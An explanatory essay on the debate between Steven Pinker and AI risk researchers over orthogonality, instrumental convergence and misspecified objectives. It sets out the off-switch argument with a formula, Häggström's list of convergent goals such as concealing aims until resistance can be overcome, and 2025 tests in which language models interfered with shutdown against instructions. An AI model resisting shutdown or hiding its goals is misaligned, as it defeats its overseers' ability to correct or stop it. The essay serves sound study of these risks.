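# How AI risk researchers answered Steven Pinker on intelligence and the goals of machines

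## What Pinker argued and what the orthogonality thesis says

Steven Pinker, an experimental psychologist at Harvard University, has argued since 2014 that people who fear a takeover by artificial intelligence (AI) confuse being intelligent with wanting power. He also argues that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would not pursue a goal stupidly. Three researchers who take the danger more seriously answered him between 2016 and 2022, in books, blog posts, a panel and a recorded debate. They are the computer scientist Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström and the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The dispute is about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

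Pinker and the AI risk researchers agree that intelligence does not determine a machine's goals, so neither side thinks a machine would turn malicious just because it became more intelligent. Each side thinks the other misapplies the idea.

### Intelligence, goals and orthogonality

Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, defined intelligence as "the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal", a wording he also used in 2014 and 2018. The definition covers finding means to a goal and does not specify where the goal comes from.

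A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach a final goal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gave an example in an early reply to Pinker, *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). A machine whose final goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would seek more computing power, but only to calculate more digits.

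The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, stated it under that name in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, and again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A superintelligence is a machine intellect far beyond the human one across most tasks that matter. The name "orthogonality" comes from geometry: if intelligence and final goals are two axes at right angles, you can't infer a system's position on one from its position on the other. Bostrom needs the "almost" because a very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal.

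The idea goes back to David Hume, who held in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. In his view, people use reason to work out what is true and what leads to what, but a passion has to supply the end. He accepted the consequence that someone who preferred the destruction of the world to a scratched finger would be making no mistake of reasoning. Bostrom draws support from Hume but does not rely on him entirely, because even if some beliefs did motivate people by themselves, it would not follow that every possible intelligent system must be built that way.

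On its modest reading, the thesis is that a very intelligent system could have a bad or pointless goal. The claim that such systems are likely is much stronger, and it needs further premises about which goals engineers will try to give their machines, how well they will succeed, and whether they will notice a failure in time. Pinker uses the separation of intelligence from goals to argue that an intelligent machine need not want power, and his critics use it to argue that an intelligent machine need not be decent. Both arguments seem legitimate to me, but we can't infer from either what the first very capable machines will do.

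Some people reject even the modest reading. The Australian blogger Brett Hall thought that a sufficiently intelligent machine built to make paperclips would eventually drop that goal for a worthier one. In reply, Häggström (2016), in *Brett Hall tells us not to worry about AI Armageddon*, set out the four things Hall seemed to be assuming:

1. There is an objectively true morality.
2. That morality gives high priority to human welfare.
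3. Any sufficiently intelligent machine can discover it.
4. Any machine that discovers it will act on it.

Häggström objected that each of these four assumptions is strong and that Hall had not noticed making them, but he did not claim to have refuted any. Pinker's early texts contain none of the four, though he reaches a similar optimism by a different argument.

### Pinker's five premises

Pinker developed his case on Edge, a website where scientists debate one another, in a November 2014 comment and the 2015 essay, and then in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Popular Science published the book's argument about AI as an extract, *We're told to fear robots*. The argument has five premises.

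Pinker's first premise is that goals are separate from intelligence, so intelligence brings no wish to dominate. He observes that jet planes fly better than eagles, yet nobody expects them to start carrying off cattle. The premise rests on the computational theory of mind, with which Pinker opens the 2015 essay. The theory explains beliefs as stored information, thinking as computation on that information, and wanting as a feedback loop like the one in a thermostat. If wanting is a separate mechanism that compares the present state of things with a target and acts on the difference, then more computation will not produce it.

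Pinker's second premise is that the wish to dominate comes from natural selection. Human reasoning evolved through competition, so in humans it comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources. A designed system need not have those goals. It could as easily resemble the shmoos of Al Capp's comic strip, ingenious creatures who barbecue themselves for humans to eat. In 2014 and 2015 Pinker put the point more provocatively, charging the pessimists with projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In its strongest form, the argument is that people find the takeover story natural because the only highly intelligent species they know is their own. His critics mostly grant this, but reply that a machine might seek power as an instrumental goal, without wanting it for its own sake.

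Premise 3 addresses a newer worry, that machines will obey instructions too literally. A machine told to keep up the water level behind a dam might flood a town, and one told to make people happy might put everyone on a dopamine drip. Pinker answers that a system that pursued one goal regardless of all else would be stupid. He writes that balancing conflicting goals "is not an add-on to intelligence" but is intelligence itself, and that the same is true of working out what a speaker means from the context. He argues that a machine that knows enough about people to rewire their brains would surely know that they never asked for it.

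The definition of intelligence here is broader than in premise 1, because it includes weighing goals against each other as well as finding the means to a given goal. Pinker could reply that the definition hasn't changed, since a system with several goals still has to find the means that best serve them together. But then someone must first make human safety one of those goals.

Under premise 4, that job falls to the engineers, who would not build a single-minded system and give it power without testing it. Pinker argues that the doomsday stories need humans brilliant enough to design an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to put it in charge of everything without a trial. He thinks the common sense that went into table saws and space heaters will be enough for AI too. He gave his best evidence for this premise in 2019, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*.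 Deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents, he pointed out, had fallen by more than 95 per cent from their peaks in the early twentieth century, because governments and engineers learned from the statistics and changed their rules and designs. That is a real achievement, and anyone who predicts that engineers will suddenly forget about safety needs to explain why.

The premise depends on having time, because learning from accidents is slow and the accidents must be survivable. In 2015 Pinker called progress in AI "hype-defyingly slow" and expected humans to be "wielding the screwdriver at every stage". MIRI did not expect faster progress than he did. In a survey it cited, the median estimate among top-cited AI scientists was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050, and MIRI thought later dates deserved more weight than the survey gave them. It wanted to start safety work early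 because it expected the problem to take decades to solve.

The fifth premise is that "superintelligence" names no real mechanism. Pinker describes intelligence as a collection of gadgets, each with knowledge of its own domain. He thinks people wrongly picture it as an elixir, with some in an animal, more in a human and a great deal in a future machine. He argues that knowledge comes from testing explanations against the world, so events in the world limit how fast an AI can learn, however fast its processor runs. He also argues that an AI could not act on the world without human cooperation. In an example he borrows from the computer scientist Ramez Naam, an AI that has designed a better chip for itself still needs a fabrication plant, with its energy, imported materials and airlocks.

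The point about experiments does not depend on how good AI is in a given year, but the evidence Pinker offered alongside it in 2018 did, and that evidence no longer holds up well. He called each existing system an "idiot savant" that could barely move beyond the task it was built for, and said he knew of no projects to build an artificial general intelligence (a machine with the full range of human abilities). That last remark was doubtful even then, since OpenAI and DeepMind both gave general AI as their aim.

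### Who answered whom

The first replies came within days. In mid-November 2014, Lanier (2014) compared the fear of AI to a religious myth in *The Myth Of AI*, and Edge invited Pinker, Russell and others to comment on his talk. MIRI answered Pinker on 18 November. It welcomed his agreement with the orthogonality thesis and told him that nobody at MIRI was worried about megalomaniac robots. Pinker and Russell both answered Edge's 2015 annual question, which was about machines that think.

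Häggström discussed the 2014 comment in his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*. He then met Pinker on 19 October 2017 at a panel on AI in the European Parliament in Brussels, where Pinker was the main speaker. By Häggström's account, Pinker also argued there that people already have nuclear war and the climate to worry about, and that one more global threat may make them give up on the future. Häggström answered that silence may kill us if the risk is real, and that if it isn't, we need no special reason to stop talking about it. Häggström (2019), in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, called it a "big shocker" to hear the 2014 claims again, one of them minutes after he had explained what was wrong with it.

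*Enlightenment Now* came out early in 2018. Russell's book *Human Compatible* followed in 2019 and argued against what he calls the standard model, the practice of building a machine around a fixed objective. In 2020 Pinker and Russell debated the matter at length on a podcast of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on existential risk. The last round was on Aaronson's blog. Aaronson writes in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that it grew in June 2022 out of emails about large language models such as GPT-3. A sequel followed in July, which New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) discussed.

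### The quarrel over Stuart Russell

One dispute was over how Pinker described Russell's views. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker listed Russell among "AI experts who are publicly skeptical" that advanced AI threatens an existential catastrophe, but Russell was by then one of the best-known AI researchers warning of such a catastrophe.

Phil Torres, a writer on existential risk who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, was the first to object. In 2018 Torres published a long critique of the book's chapter on existential threats, going through part of it paragraph by paragraph. Torres admired much of Pinker's other work but accused him of quoting scholars out of context, relying on magazine articles when there was scholarly literature on the subject, and attacking positions that nobody held. Pinker had presented the debate as a contest between optimists and pessimists. Torres replied that most people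 who study these risks are enthusiastic about technology, and that their warnings are like those of a doctor who tells a patient to change his habits while there is time. In January 2019 Torres repeated the main charges, including the one about Russell, in an essay for the magazine Salon.

Pinker replied by email to the biologist Jerry Coyne, who posted the letter on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. Pinker began by saying that Torres was making a career of the AI threat, so a book that dismissed the threat endangered that career. He conceded that Russell worries about "poorly designed" systems. But he said the same article finds "reasons for optimism" and lists five ways of managing the risk, which he took as reasons why the fears were ill-conceived to begin with. He accused Russell of a habit common among people who spread fear of AI, who imagine an outlandish technology without safeguards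 and then announce that we must have safeguards. He wrote that a machine with the single goal of making paperclips would be artificial but "not in the least bit I" (intelligent), and that no one would build one when even his food processor has a safety guard.

The article in question is Russell's 2015 answer on Edge, and it is short enough to check. Russell's theme is that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". A machine may be superb at maximizing whatever it maximizes and still do terrible things, if its objective is out of line with human values. He writes that the combination could lead to "species-ending problems" if the machines are more capable than we are, and that he does not expect a solution to be easy in practice. The five reasons for optimism come after that:

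- There is a vast record of what people do and of how other people judge it.
- Machines can share what they learn about human values.
- Companies have money to make from solving the problem.
- Learning human values does not look intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works.
- A cautious machine, unsure of what people want, could be made to ask before it did anything serious.

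Russell concludes that the field needs to change its goal, from pure intelligence to intelligence provably aligned with human values.

Häggström answered on 30 January 2019. He wrote that Pinker imagines existential-risk researchers as people who proclaim that we are doomed. In Häggström's account, Russell didn't match that image because he said that there are risks and ways to avoid them, so Pinker counted him among the sceptics, even though proposing ways to avert a danger doesn't mean denying it.

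Torres and Häggström are plainly right about what Russell believes, and the listing was an error. Pinker's reply does contain a better argument, which doesn't depend on Russell's beliefs. If the remedies will arrive anyway in the ordinary course of engineering, the danger may be small. But that is Pinker's inference, and Russell's text gives reason to doubt it, because Russell thinks his colleagues treat choosing the objective as someone else's job. In the book, Pinker also quotes with approval Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" because they just call it building bridges. Pinker takes this to mean that safe AI is simply AI. The remark would fit Russell's complaint just as well, since bridges stay up because engineers long ago made preventing collapse part of their job.

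Pinker has more of a case on the other quotations. He quoted a line about the seductions of apocalyptic thinking from Eric Zencey, who does fear an apocalypse, and said he used it as an apt saying, not as a report of Zencey's position. That defense seems fair for an aphorism, but it doesn't work for a list of who believes what.

### Pinker's views since 2023

Pinker did not change his mind about the main point after capable chatbots arrived. He was harsher than before in an email exchange with the writer Richard Hanania, published as *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. He says that the argument for catastrophe piles one dubious assumption on another and "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain of hypotheticals", in a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023).

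Pinker gives some ground in a December 2023 Quillette interview, *There's Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History*. He restates premises 1, 2 and 5 and calls AI doomerism "a bad turn" for effective altruism, the charitable movement. But he admits that language models had achieved a grasp of grammar he would have thought unlikely. On premise 3, he says that single-minded pursuit of a goal is "the kind of stupidity you might have in a single network" trained to reach it, which is how deep learning works. The network's means of reaching the goal are spread across billions of connection weights, where no one can read them. He proposes a hybrid design with explicit goals and constraints that people could inspect. So by 2023 he saw the failure he had called self-refuting in 2018 as a weakness of the leading method of building AI, though still nothing like a threat to the species.

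The argument resumed in 2026, when the blogger Scott Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's posts on social media, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) replied on 26 September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, under the line "The dangers of AI are real, but doomerism may be counterproductive", which was similar to what he had said in Brussels nine years earlier. Alexander (2026) responded in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He agreed that live debates are a poor way to find the truth and called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable", but said he would answer Pinker's arguments anyway.

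Then, on 18 November, Pinker was listed first among the signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an attack on Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, ahead of its sale of shares to the public. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control while it "races to build it first", and of using its reputation for safety to court investors. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) called the signatories a rare coalition. The mixed group includes Nate Soares, the president of MIRI; Torres; and Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, whom Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, identifies with the movement to accelerate AI.

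People can sign the statement whether or not they believe the warning about losing control, because it attributes that warning to Anthropic. They may object that the company is ignoring the warning or that it is exploiting it. Pinker's signature therefore does not show that he now accepts existential risk from AI, and what he published afterwards suggests that he does not. The subtitle of his 23 November essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), distinguishes "AI safety" from "AI doom". Four days later, the podcast *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026) introduced him as someone who thinks that the arguments of AI builders who fear extinction "deserve a lot more scrutiny".

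Pinker's signature may still weaken his case for premise 4 somewhat. He had counted on engineers' ordinary caution, and he has now put his name to the charge that one of the leading firms is "reckless". He could fairly answer that such public criticism is the feedback he credited in 2019 with making technology safe. The premise would then depend on outside pressure on the builders rather than on their good sense.

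## Whether a machine must want power in order to seek it

Someone can accept Pinker's first two premises, that intelligence brings no wish to dominate and that the human wish comes from natural selection, and still expect a machine to seek power. It might do so because power helps it achieve some other goal, as a driver seeks petrol in order to get somewhere. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals make the same instrumental goals useful, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed the idea in 2008, and Bostrom (2012) presented it alongside the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. Häggström calls the two theses together Omohundro-Bostrom theory.

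### The coffee and the switch

Russell's short version is "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead", a line that Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, a sceptical essay, recommends for printing on mugs. The longer version has four steps:

1. A machine has the final goal of getting coffee to its owner.
2. It plans, which means that it predicts the result of each action open to it and takes the one with the best prospects.
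3. Its predictions include the possibility that someone will switch it off on the way, in which case no coffee arrives.
4. Disabling the switch removes that possibility, so the plan with the best prospects includes disabling the switch.

Suppose the machine succeeds with probability 0.80 if its off switch works and 0.99 if it disables the switch first. (These invented figures imply that someone presses the switch on about 19% of trips.) A machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee will disable the switch because that raises its chance of success. It doesn't need to fear death or be programmed to protect itself.

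To see how far this generalizes, let *p* be the chance that someone presses a working switch. Let *V*<sub>on</sub> be how well the machine expects its goal to fare if it keeps running, and *V*<sub>off</sub> how well if it doesn't. Let *c* be whatever its objective counts against tampering with the switch. Leaving the switch alone is worth (1 − *p*)*V*<sub>on</sub> + *pV*<sub>off</sub>, and disabling it is worth *V*<sub>on</sub> − *c*. The machine therefore disables the switch when

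*p*(*V*<sub>on</sub> − *V*<sub>off</sub>) > *c*.

For the coffee machine, the left side is 0.19 and the right side is zero. Replacing coffee with weather forecasts or vaccines would change the numbers but not the preference, as long as the goal fares better with the machine running. If a second machine would fetch the coffee just as reliably, the two values are equal and the first machine has no reason to touch the switch.

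The argument also makes four assumptions about the machine, and many real systems don't meet at least one of them. First, the machine has to plan, which a thermostat doesn't. Second, its model of the world has to include the switch. A chess engine plans well, but its model covers only the board, so it does nothing when someone closes the program. Third, the machine needs a way to act on the switch. Fourth, any penalty its objective places on that act must be too small to change its choice. A penalty of 0.05 would leave the coffee machine's choice unchanged, while a penalty of 0.25 would reverse it. The penalty would also have to cover every other way of bringing about the same result, which is hard to specify in an objective.

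### Häggström's reply and the Brussels panel

In his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*, Häggström allowed that there might be good reasons for dismissing a dangerous breakthrough, but he couldn't find them in the literature and wanted some of the sceptics to "pull themselves together and write down their arguments". The following year he answered the science writer Michael Shermer, who had used Pinker's argument to say that a computer without emotions would have no aggression and so would not wipe anyone out. Häggström replied that by this reasoning nobody need worry about a heat-seeking missile, which can't feel aggression either. The missile example answers Shermer well but Pinker only partly, because the missile's designers chose its target. The coffee machine is a better answer to Pinker, because its designers never chose to have it resist them.

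STOA (2017), the European Parliament's office for assessing science and technology, reports that Pinker's keynote at the Brussels panel in October 2017 used long-run measurements of human wellbeing to argue for optimism about the future in general, and that the panel then turned to AI. Four days later Häggström published an account summarizing Pinker's case on AI in four points, the first of which was the worry about overwhelming the public.

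The second argument was that the Millennium bug had caused no global catastrophe, and that people who talk about AI risk may be competing for status and research grants. Neither point is relevant to whether a planning machine would resist being switched off. Häggström thought the argument sounded like climate denial, though he granted that the case for climate risk is considerably more solid.

Pinker's third point was that nobody has to program a machine with bad goals, and he asked why anyone would be so stupid as to program in self-preservation at all costs. This annoyed Häggström, who had explained "just 20 or so minutes" earlier how self-preservation could arise without anyone programming it.

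The fourth point was that a superintelligence might have a female psychology, with compassion and motherhood, instead of a male one. Häggström found this barely more relevant than asking whether the next exoplanet discovered will be male or female. That is a little unfair, because real compassion in a machine would count against harming people and so raise *c*. But Pinker gave no reason to expect compassion, and as Häggström had told Shermer, describing a harmless possibility doesn't rule out a dangerous one.

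Häggström explained the theory at more length in the European Parliament's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018), a collection of essays by the four panelists other than Pinker (Spanish edition: Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?*, 2018). He separated two questions, whether superintelligence will ever arrive and what it would then be inclined to do. In Brussels, the computer scientist Peter Bentley had disputed the first and Pinker the second. Besides survival, Häggström lists four instrumental goals: acquiring hardware and other resources, improving one's own software and hardware, keeping one's final goal intact, and, for a machine whose goal conflicts with human values, keeping a low profile until it can easily overcome resistance.

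The goal of keeping one's goal is the least obvious of these. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximizer that considers switching to conserving ecosystems. Because it hasn't switched yet, it still judges the change by the number of paperclips, and the change would be a bad idea by that standard. So the machine keeps its goal, and for the same reason it would probably not let people alter the goal later.

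The chapter also quotes the remark that had annoyed Häggström. Pinker said that a machine with the goal of survival would do anything to survive, even destroy us, and that "the way to avoid this is: don't build such stupid systems!" Häggström's complaint is justified, because he had been talking about survival as an instrumental goal that nobody programs in, and Pinker was warning against programming it in as a final goal. Pinker's advice could still apply if it meant not building planners whose objectives include no penalty for resisting us, but then he would need to say how to build planners whose objectives do.

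### How general the theory is

Häggström can sound surer of the theory on his blog than in his academic work. In November 2018 he called the writer Johan Norberg "dead wrong" for repeating Pinker's argument in a video, saying that the best available theory predicts rivalrous behaviour almost regardless of the final goal. But in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), he tested the theory in four ways and stressed how tentative it is.

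One challenge comes from goals that refer to the machine itself. In the Parliament chapter, Häggström had given the example of a machine whose goal is to stay less intelligent than an average dog of 2017. A superintelligence with that goal would be failing at it, but the example is contrived. The physicist Max Tegmark raises a second challenge. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he accepts the case for self-preservation, since shutdown would be "the ultimate hardware degradation", but doubts that a goal stated in human terms would stay well defined once a machine understood the world as an arrangement of particles. The third challenge is moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Brett Hall seemed to assume this view when he expected a paperclip machine to drop its goal.

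The fourth challenge, the messiness of human motivation, supports Pinker most. People are the most capable planners known, yet they don't behave as if they had a single final goal. Their goals conflict and drift, and means can become ends. *Häggström on AI Motivations and Risk* (2019), a podcast interview, also discusses incoherent goals and problems with the distinction between final and instrumental goals. Häggström judged all four challenges "far from conclusive" but saw them as reasons for caution about the theory's predictions.

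He later helped find an exception. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which he co-wrote, considers a machine whose goals other agents can partly observe. If those agents would bargain or cooperate more readily with a machine that had different goals, the machine may have an instrumental reason to change its goals that outweighs its reason to preserve them.

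Other philosophers have disputed the claim that almost any final goal would lead a machine to seek power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports an analysis by Dmitri Gallow, who asked what a rational agent would tend to do if its basic desires were chosen at random. He found biases toward some kinds of choice but none toward survival, to which he gave no better than even odds. In the formula above, a random desire is as likely to make *V*<sub>off</sub> larger than *V*<sub>on</sub> as the reverse, because many conceivable goals would be better served once the machine is gone.

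That correction is right, because "almost any final goal" is too strong if it covers every logically possible goal. But engineers don't choose goals at random. They build machines to do jobs, and a machine can usually do its job better if it keeps running. The coffee argument still holds for such goals, which are the ones Pinker and his critics disagree about.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the thesis but argues that it may not predict much, because one often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad raises five challenges to the leading attempts to prove mathematically that artificial agents will probably seek power.

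*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) comes closest to Pinker's view. It objects that these scenarios assume a unitary optimizer, in which one overriding goal determines everything else. It argues that organisms instead survive by being flexible and opportunistic, and that AI models learn from texts full of diverse human values. But the argument still applies to a machine with many goals, because the machine can plan for the best overall result and *V* can stand for that. The argument would not apply to a system with no stable ranking of results, but nobody could predict that such a system would leave the switch alone either.

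### The iPhone and the bee

Pinker took up the argument in a 2020 debate with Russell, and the Future of Life Institute published the transcript as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations*. He first states the argument fairly, saying that a machine can't achieve X if it doesn't exist, so survival becomes a subgoal of X. He then adds that the machine would have to maximize its survival "at all costs", and calls the reasoning fallacious. His first counterexample is his iPhone, which does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet or letting the battery run down. A company could program a phone to whine and refuse orders as its power ran low, he says, but nobody would buy one. His second is the honeybee, which stings to protect its colony even though its barbed stinger tears loose and it dies.

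The iPhone is a weak counterexample because it fails the first assumption. It doesn't work out what will happen to its tasks if it lands in the toilet, so the theory doesn't apply to it. The point about customers is better. Buyers would reject a phone that openly resisted them, so companies have a reason to remove such behaviour wherever they can see it. They have less reason to look for resistance that appears only after the sale, in unusual situations.

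If anything in a bee corresponds to a final goal, it is the survival of the colony, and the bee's own survival gives way when the two conflict. The bee can still harm the person it stings. Instrumental convergence allows for this. Bostrom wrote, in a passage *The Veto Variable* quotes, that agents would care instrumentally about their survival "to some degree" under a fairly wide range of conditions. The bee is a counterexample to the claim that an intelligent system must always put its own survival first, but Bostrom didn't make that claim.

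Still, both examples support a premise that Pinker's argument needs. A phone does many difficult things and a bee navigates and forages well, but neither kind of competence always comes with self-protection. Anyone who expects a machine to protect itself has to argue from its goals and planning, not from its intelligence alone.

Russell agreed with Pinker that a will to dominance is not the problem. He said "I don't know of any serious thinkers in the X-risk community" who think it is, and he called the idea a straw man. Pinker had objected shortly before that Russell, in comparing humans with chimpanzees and American generals with Iraqi ones, assumed that smarter systems would compete with us. Russell cited Omohundro for the actual argument, which is that a powerful optimizer with any finite list of goals will try to gain computing power and other resources that help it achieve those goals.

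By 2025 some AI systems could plan around an off switch, and researchers tested them. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave language models simple problems to solve on a computer and warned them that it would shut down before they finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of runs, despite an explicit instruction not to. When a reader quoted that figure in a discussion at Human Progress, the sceptical author replied that the same models comply perfectly under different wording, which looks more like role-play than a stable drive to stay alive. He is probably right that the models have no such drive, but role-play that prevents a shutdown is still a problem for the person trying to turn the system off. Instrumental convergence doesn't require a drive to stay alive. It predicts resistance when a task is unfinished, as in these tests, but it doesn't explain why the wording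 matters so much.

### The first charge of misreading

In his 2018 extract in Popular Science, Pinker wrote that "no law of complex systems" turns intelligent agents into ruthless conquistadors. His critics answer that they never proposed one. Pinker takes them to argue that intelligence leads to domination, but they argue that goals combined with planning do. In their argument, intelligence improves a machine's planning and makes its resistance harder to overcome, but it doesn't supply a motive.

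The charge is right about what Pinker wrote up to 2018 and what he said in Brussels, but only partly right about 2020, when he stated the instrumental argument and answered an exaggerated version of it. His critics also partly invited the misreading. Häggström's chapter and Russell's side of the debate both compare humans under superintelligence to chimpanzees under humans, and a reader could easily conclude that the smarter species dominates because it is smarter. The comparison is about who would win a conflict, and the coffee argument is needed to explain why there would be one.

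Premises 1 and 2 are therefore true, but they don't make a planning machine safe. Pinker also needs the machine's objective to penalize resisting people heavily enough, and he expects ordinary intelligence and engineering to produce such an objective.

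## Whether an intelligent machine could pursue a harmful goal

Pinker relies on a machine's intelligence (premise 3) and its engineers' common sense (premise 4) to keep the machine's objective harmless. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell argued that neither is enough as long as researchers keep building AI in the usual way.

### The standard model

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the standard model. People give a machine a fixed objective, and the machine looks for the actions that best achieve it. Similarly, control engineers minimize a cost function, statisticians minimize a loss function, and decision theorists take a person's preferences as given. They seldom discuss where the objective should come from.

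In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell argues that people can't specify an objective completely and correctly, and can't foresee what a machine with superhuman abilities would do with an incorrect one. He says greater intelligence won't fix the objective, just as making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

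The roboticist Rodney Brooks had made a claim very close to premise 3. He thought no program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of the goals people set it, yet fail to understand the problems it was causing them. Russell answers that the program might understand these problems perfectly well and still cause them, because avoiding them isn't part of its objective. If its best plan causes problems for people, then people must value something they left out of its goals.

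Russell also criticizes Pinker by name for arguing that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" would take care of the risks. He replies that this culture produced Chernobyl, Fukushima and global warming. He adds that a working safety culture consists of people pointing out how a design could fail, and that in AI "the standard model is the failure mode".

The second reply is better. Pinker can dispute what the accidents prove. In 2020 he said that Chernobyl killed fewer people than fossil fuels kill in a day, and that exaggerated fear of nuclear power has made climate change harder to solve. But he can't easily credit engineers' vigilance with keeping AI safe and also object when an engineer warns about its dangers. He answered that stories about human extinction are not ordinary engineering warnings.

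### The argument over the word "intelligent"

Pinker and Russell debated this question on a Future of Life Institute podcast released on 15 June 2020. When the host, Lucas Perry, turned to existential risk, Pinker compared AI to a car. He said that nobody designs a car only to get from A to B as fast as possible, and that designers also install brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He argued that even stupid artifacts have more than one goal, so it is absurd to imagine an intelligent one with a single goal.

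Russell replied that Bostrom's paperclip machine is a thought experiment about how badly people judge the consequences of innocent-looking goals. He proposed dropping the word "intelligent", because Pinker was using it to mean "always behaves in whatever way we think we wish". By that definition, he said, there is no problem, but someone still has to work out how to build such a machine. He preferred the term "superoptimizer" for a machine that is extremely good at achieving whatever objective it has.

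Pinker accepted that a super-optimizer with one goal would be a menace, but insisted that "a super-optimizer that pursued a single goal is self-evidently unintelligent". By his 2015 definition of intelligence, the ability to find novel means to a goal, such a machine would be very intelligent. Chess programs, for example, play well with only one goal.

Russell then argued that the number of goals doesn't matter. A machine with several goals must trade them off when they conflict, which produces a single ranking of possible futures. The designers of Pinker's car, for example, must decide how much speed to give up for quiet. The machine's ranking needs to match the human one, and Russell thinks it inevitably won't. An objective with a thousand terms would probably omit a million others that never occurred to anyone. His example is the color of the sky, which appears on no list of human values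 because nobody is proposing to change it. Many people would still be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

Pinker answered that "the scare stories all involve systems that are given a single goal". Russell said that the stories are used to refute simple solutions one at a time, as philosophers do with simple theories of the good. He added that if Pinker thought the right objective was easy to specify, perhaps Pinker could write it out in his next paper.

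### What happens to the things left out

A small example shows why leaving something out of an objective can matter. Suppose that people value three things and have 100 units of resources to divide among them. The true value of a division is the product of the three amounts, so a division that gives nothing to one of them is worthless. Suppose also that an optimizer's objective lists only the first two things and scores a division by the product of their amounts. The optimizer can keep raising the score by moving units from the third thing to the first two until none are left to move. The table shows this process from a starting division of 20, 20 and 60.

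| Division of the 100 units | Score on the objective | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 60 | 400 | 24,000 |
| 30, 30, 40 | 900 | 36,000 |
| 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 1,111 | about 37,000 |
| 40, 40, 20 | 1,600 | 32,000 |
| 45, 45, 10 | 2,025 | 20,250 |
| 50, 50, 0 | 2,500 | 0 |

Adding the third thing to the objective solves the problem only if people value nothing else. If they also value a fourth thing, the optimizer will split the units equally among the three in its objective and leave none for the fourth, so the true value will again be zero.

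The same table supports Pinker's best argument. An optimizer does only good if it is too weak to get past the third row or can't change the amount of the third thing. For example, if the division is 10, 30 and 60 and the machine may only move units between the first two, it will settle on 20, 20 and 60, raising the true value from 18,000 to 24,000. Most of the machines people use are limited in one of these ways, and Pinker recommended building "tools that solve specific problems" instead of general optimizers.

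But the table also shows a problem with relying on testing. Someone who watched the machine only from the first row to the third would see the score and the true value rise together, and would have no reason to expect the change that follows.

The example depends on the true value being the product of the three amounts. If it were their sum, 50, 50 and 0 would be as good as an equal split. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out more generally when omissions do harm. They imagine a world of limited resources with several attributes that people value, and a robot whose objective covers only some of them. If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because if one were above its minimum, the robot could still trade some of it for an attribute in its objective.

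That result alone doesn't imply disaster, because the lowest level may be tolerable. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which continued optimization eventually pushes human welfare below any given level. Roughly, moving the world too far in any direction must make the resulting state either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under some technical assumptions, diminishing returns satisfy the first condition, and people's values do seem to have them.

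Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two remedies. The robot could keep the omitted attributes as they are, or people could watch it and revise its objective at regular intervals. The second is close to what Pinker means by engineering. It works in their model only if the robot doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or interfere with their attempts to change its objective. A machine that resists being switched off would violate the last condition.

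In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that catastrophe comes from competence rather than the stupidity Pinker describes, since a machine acting at random would rarely do much harm. For objectives that judge a machine only by outcomes, they give a lower bound on how much information about human preferences an objective must contain to be safe. The bound has the form *K*/*p*, where *K* grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome, and *p* is the chance that a capable machine could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. When *p* is tiny, most of the safe outcomes a designer names will be unreachable, so the designer has to name a huge number of alternatives.

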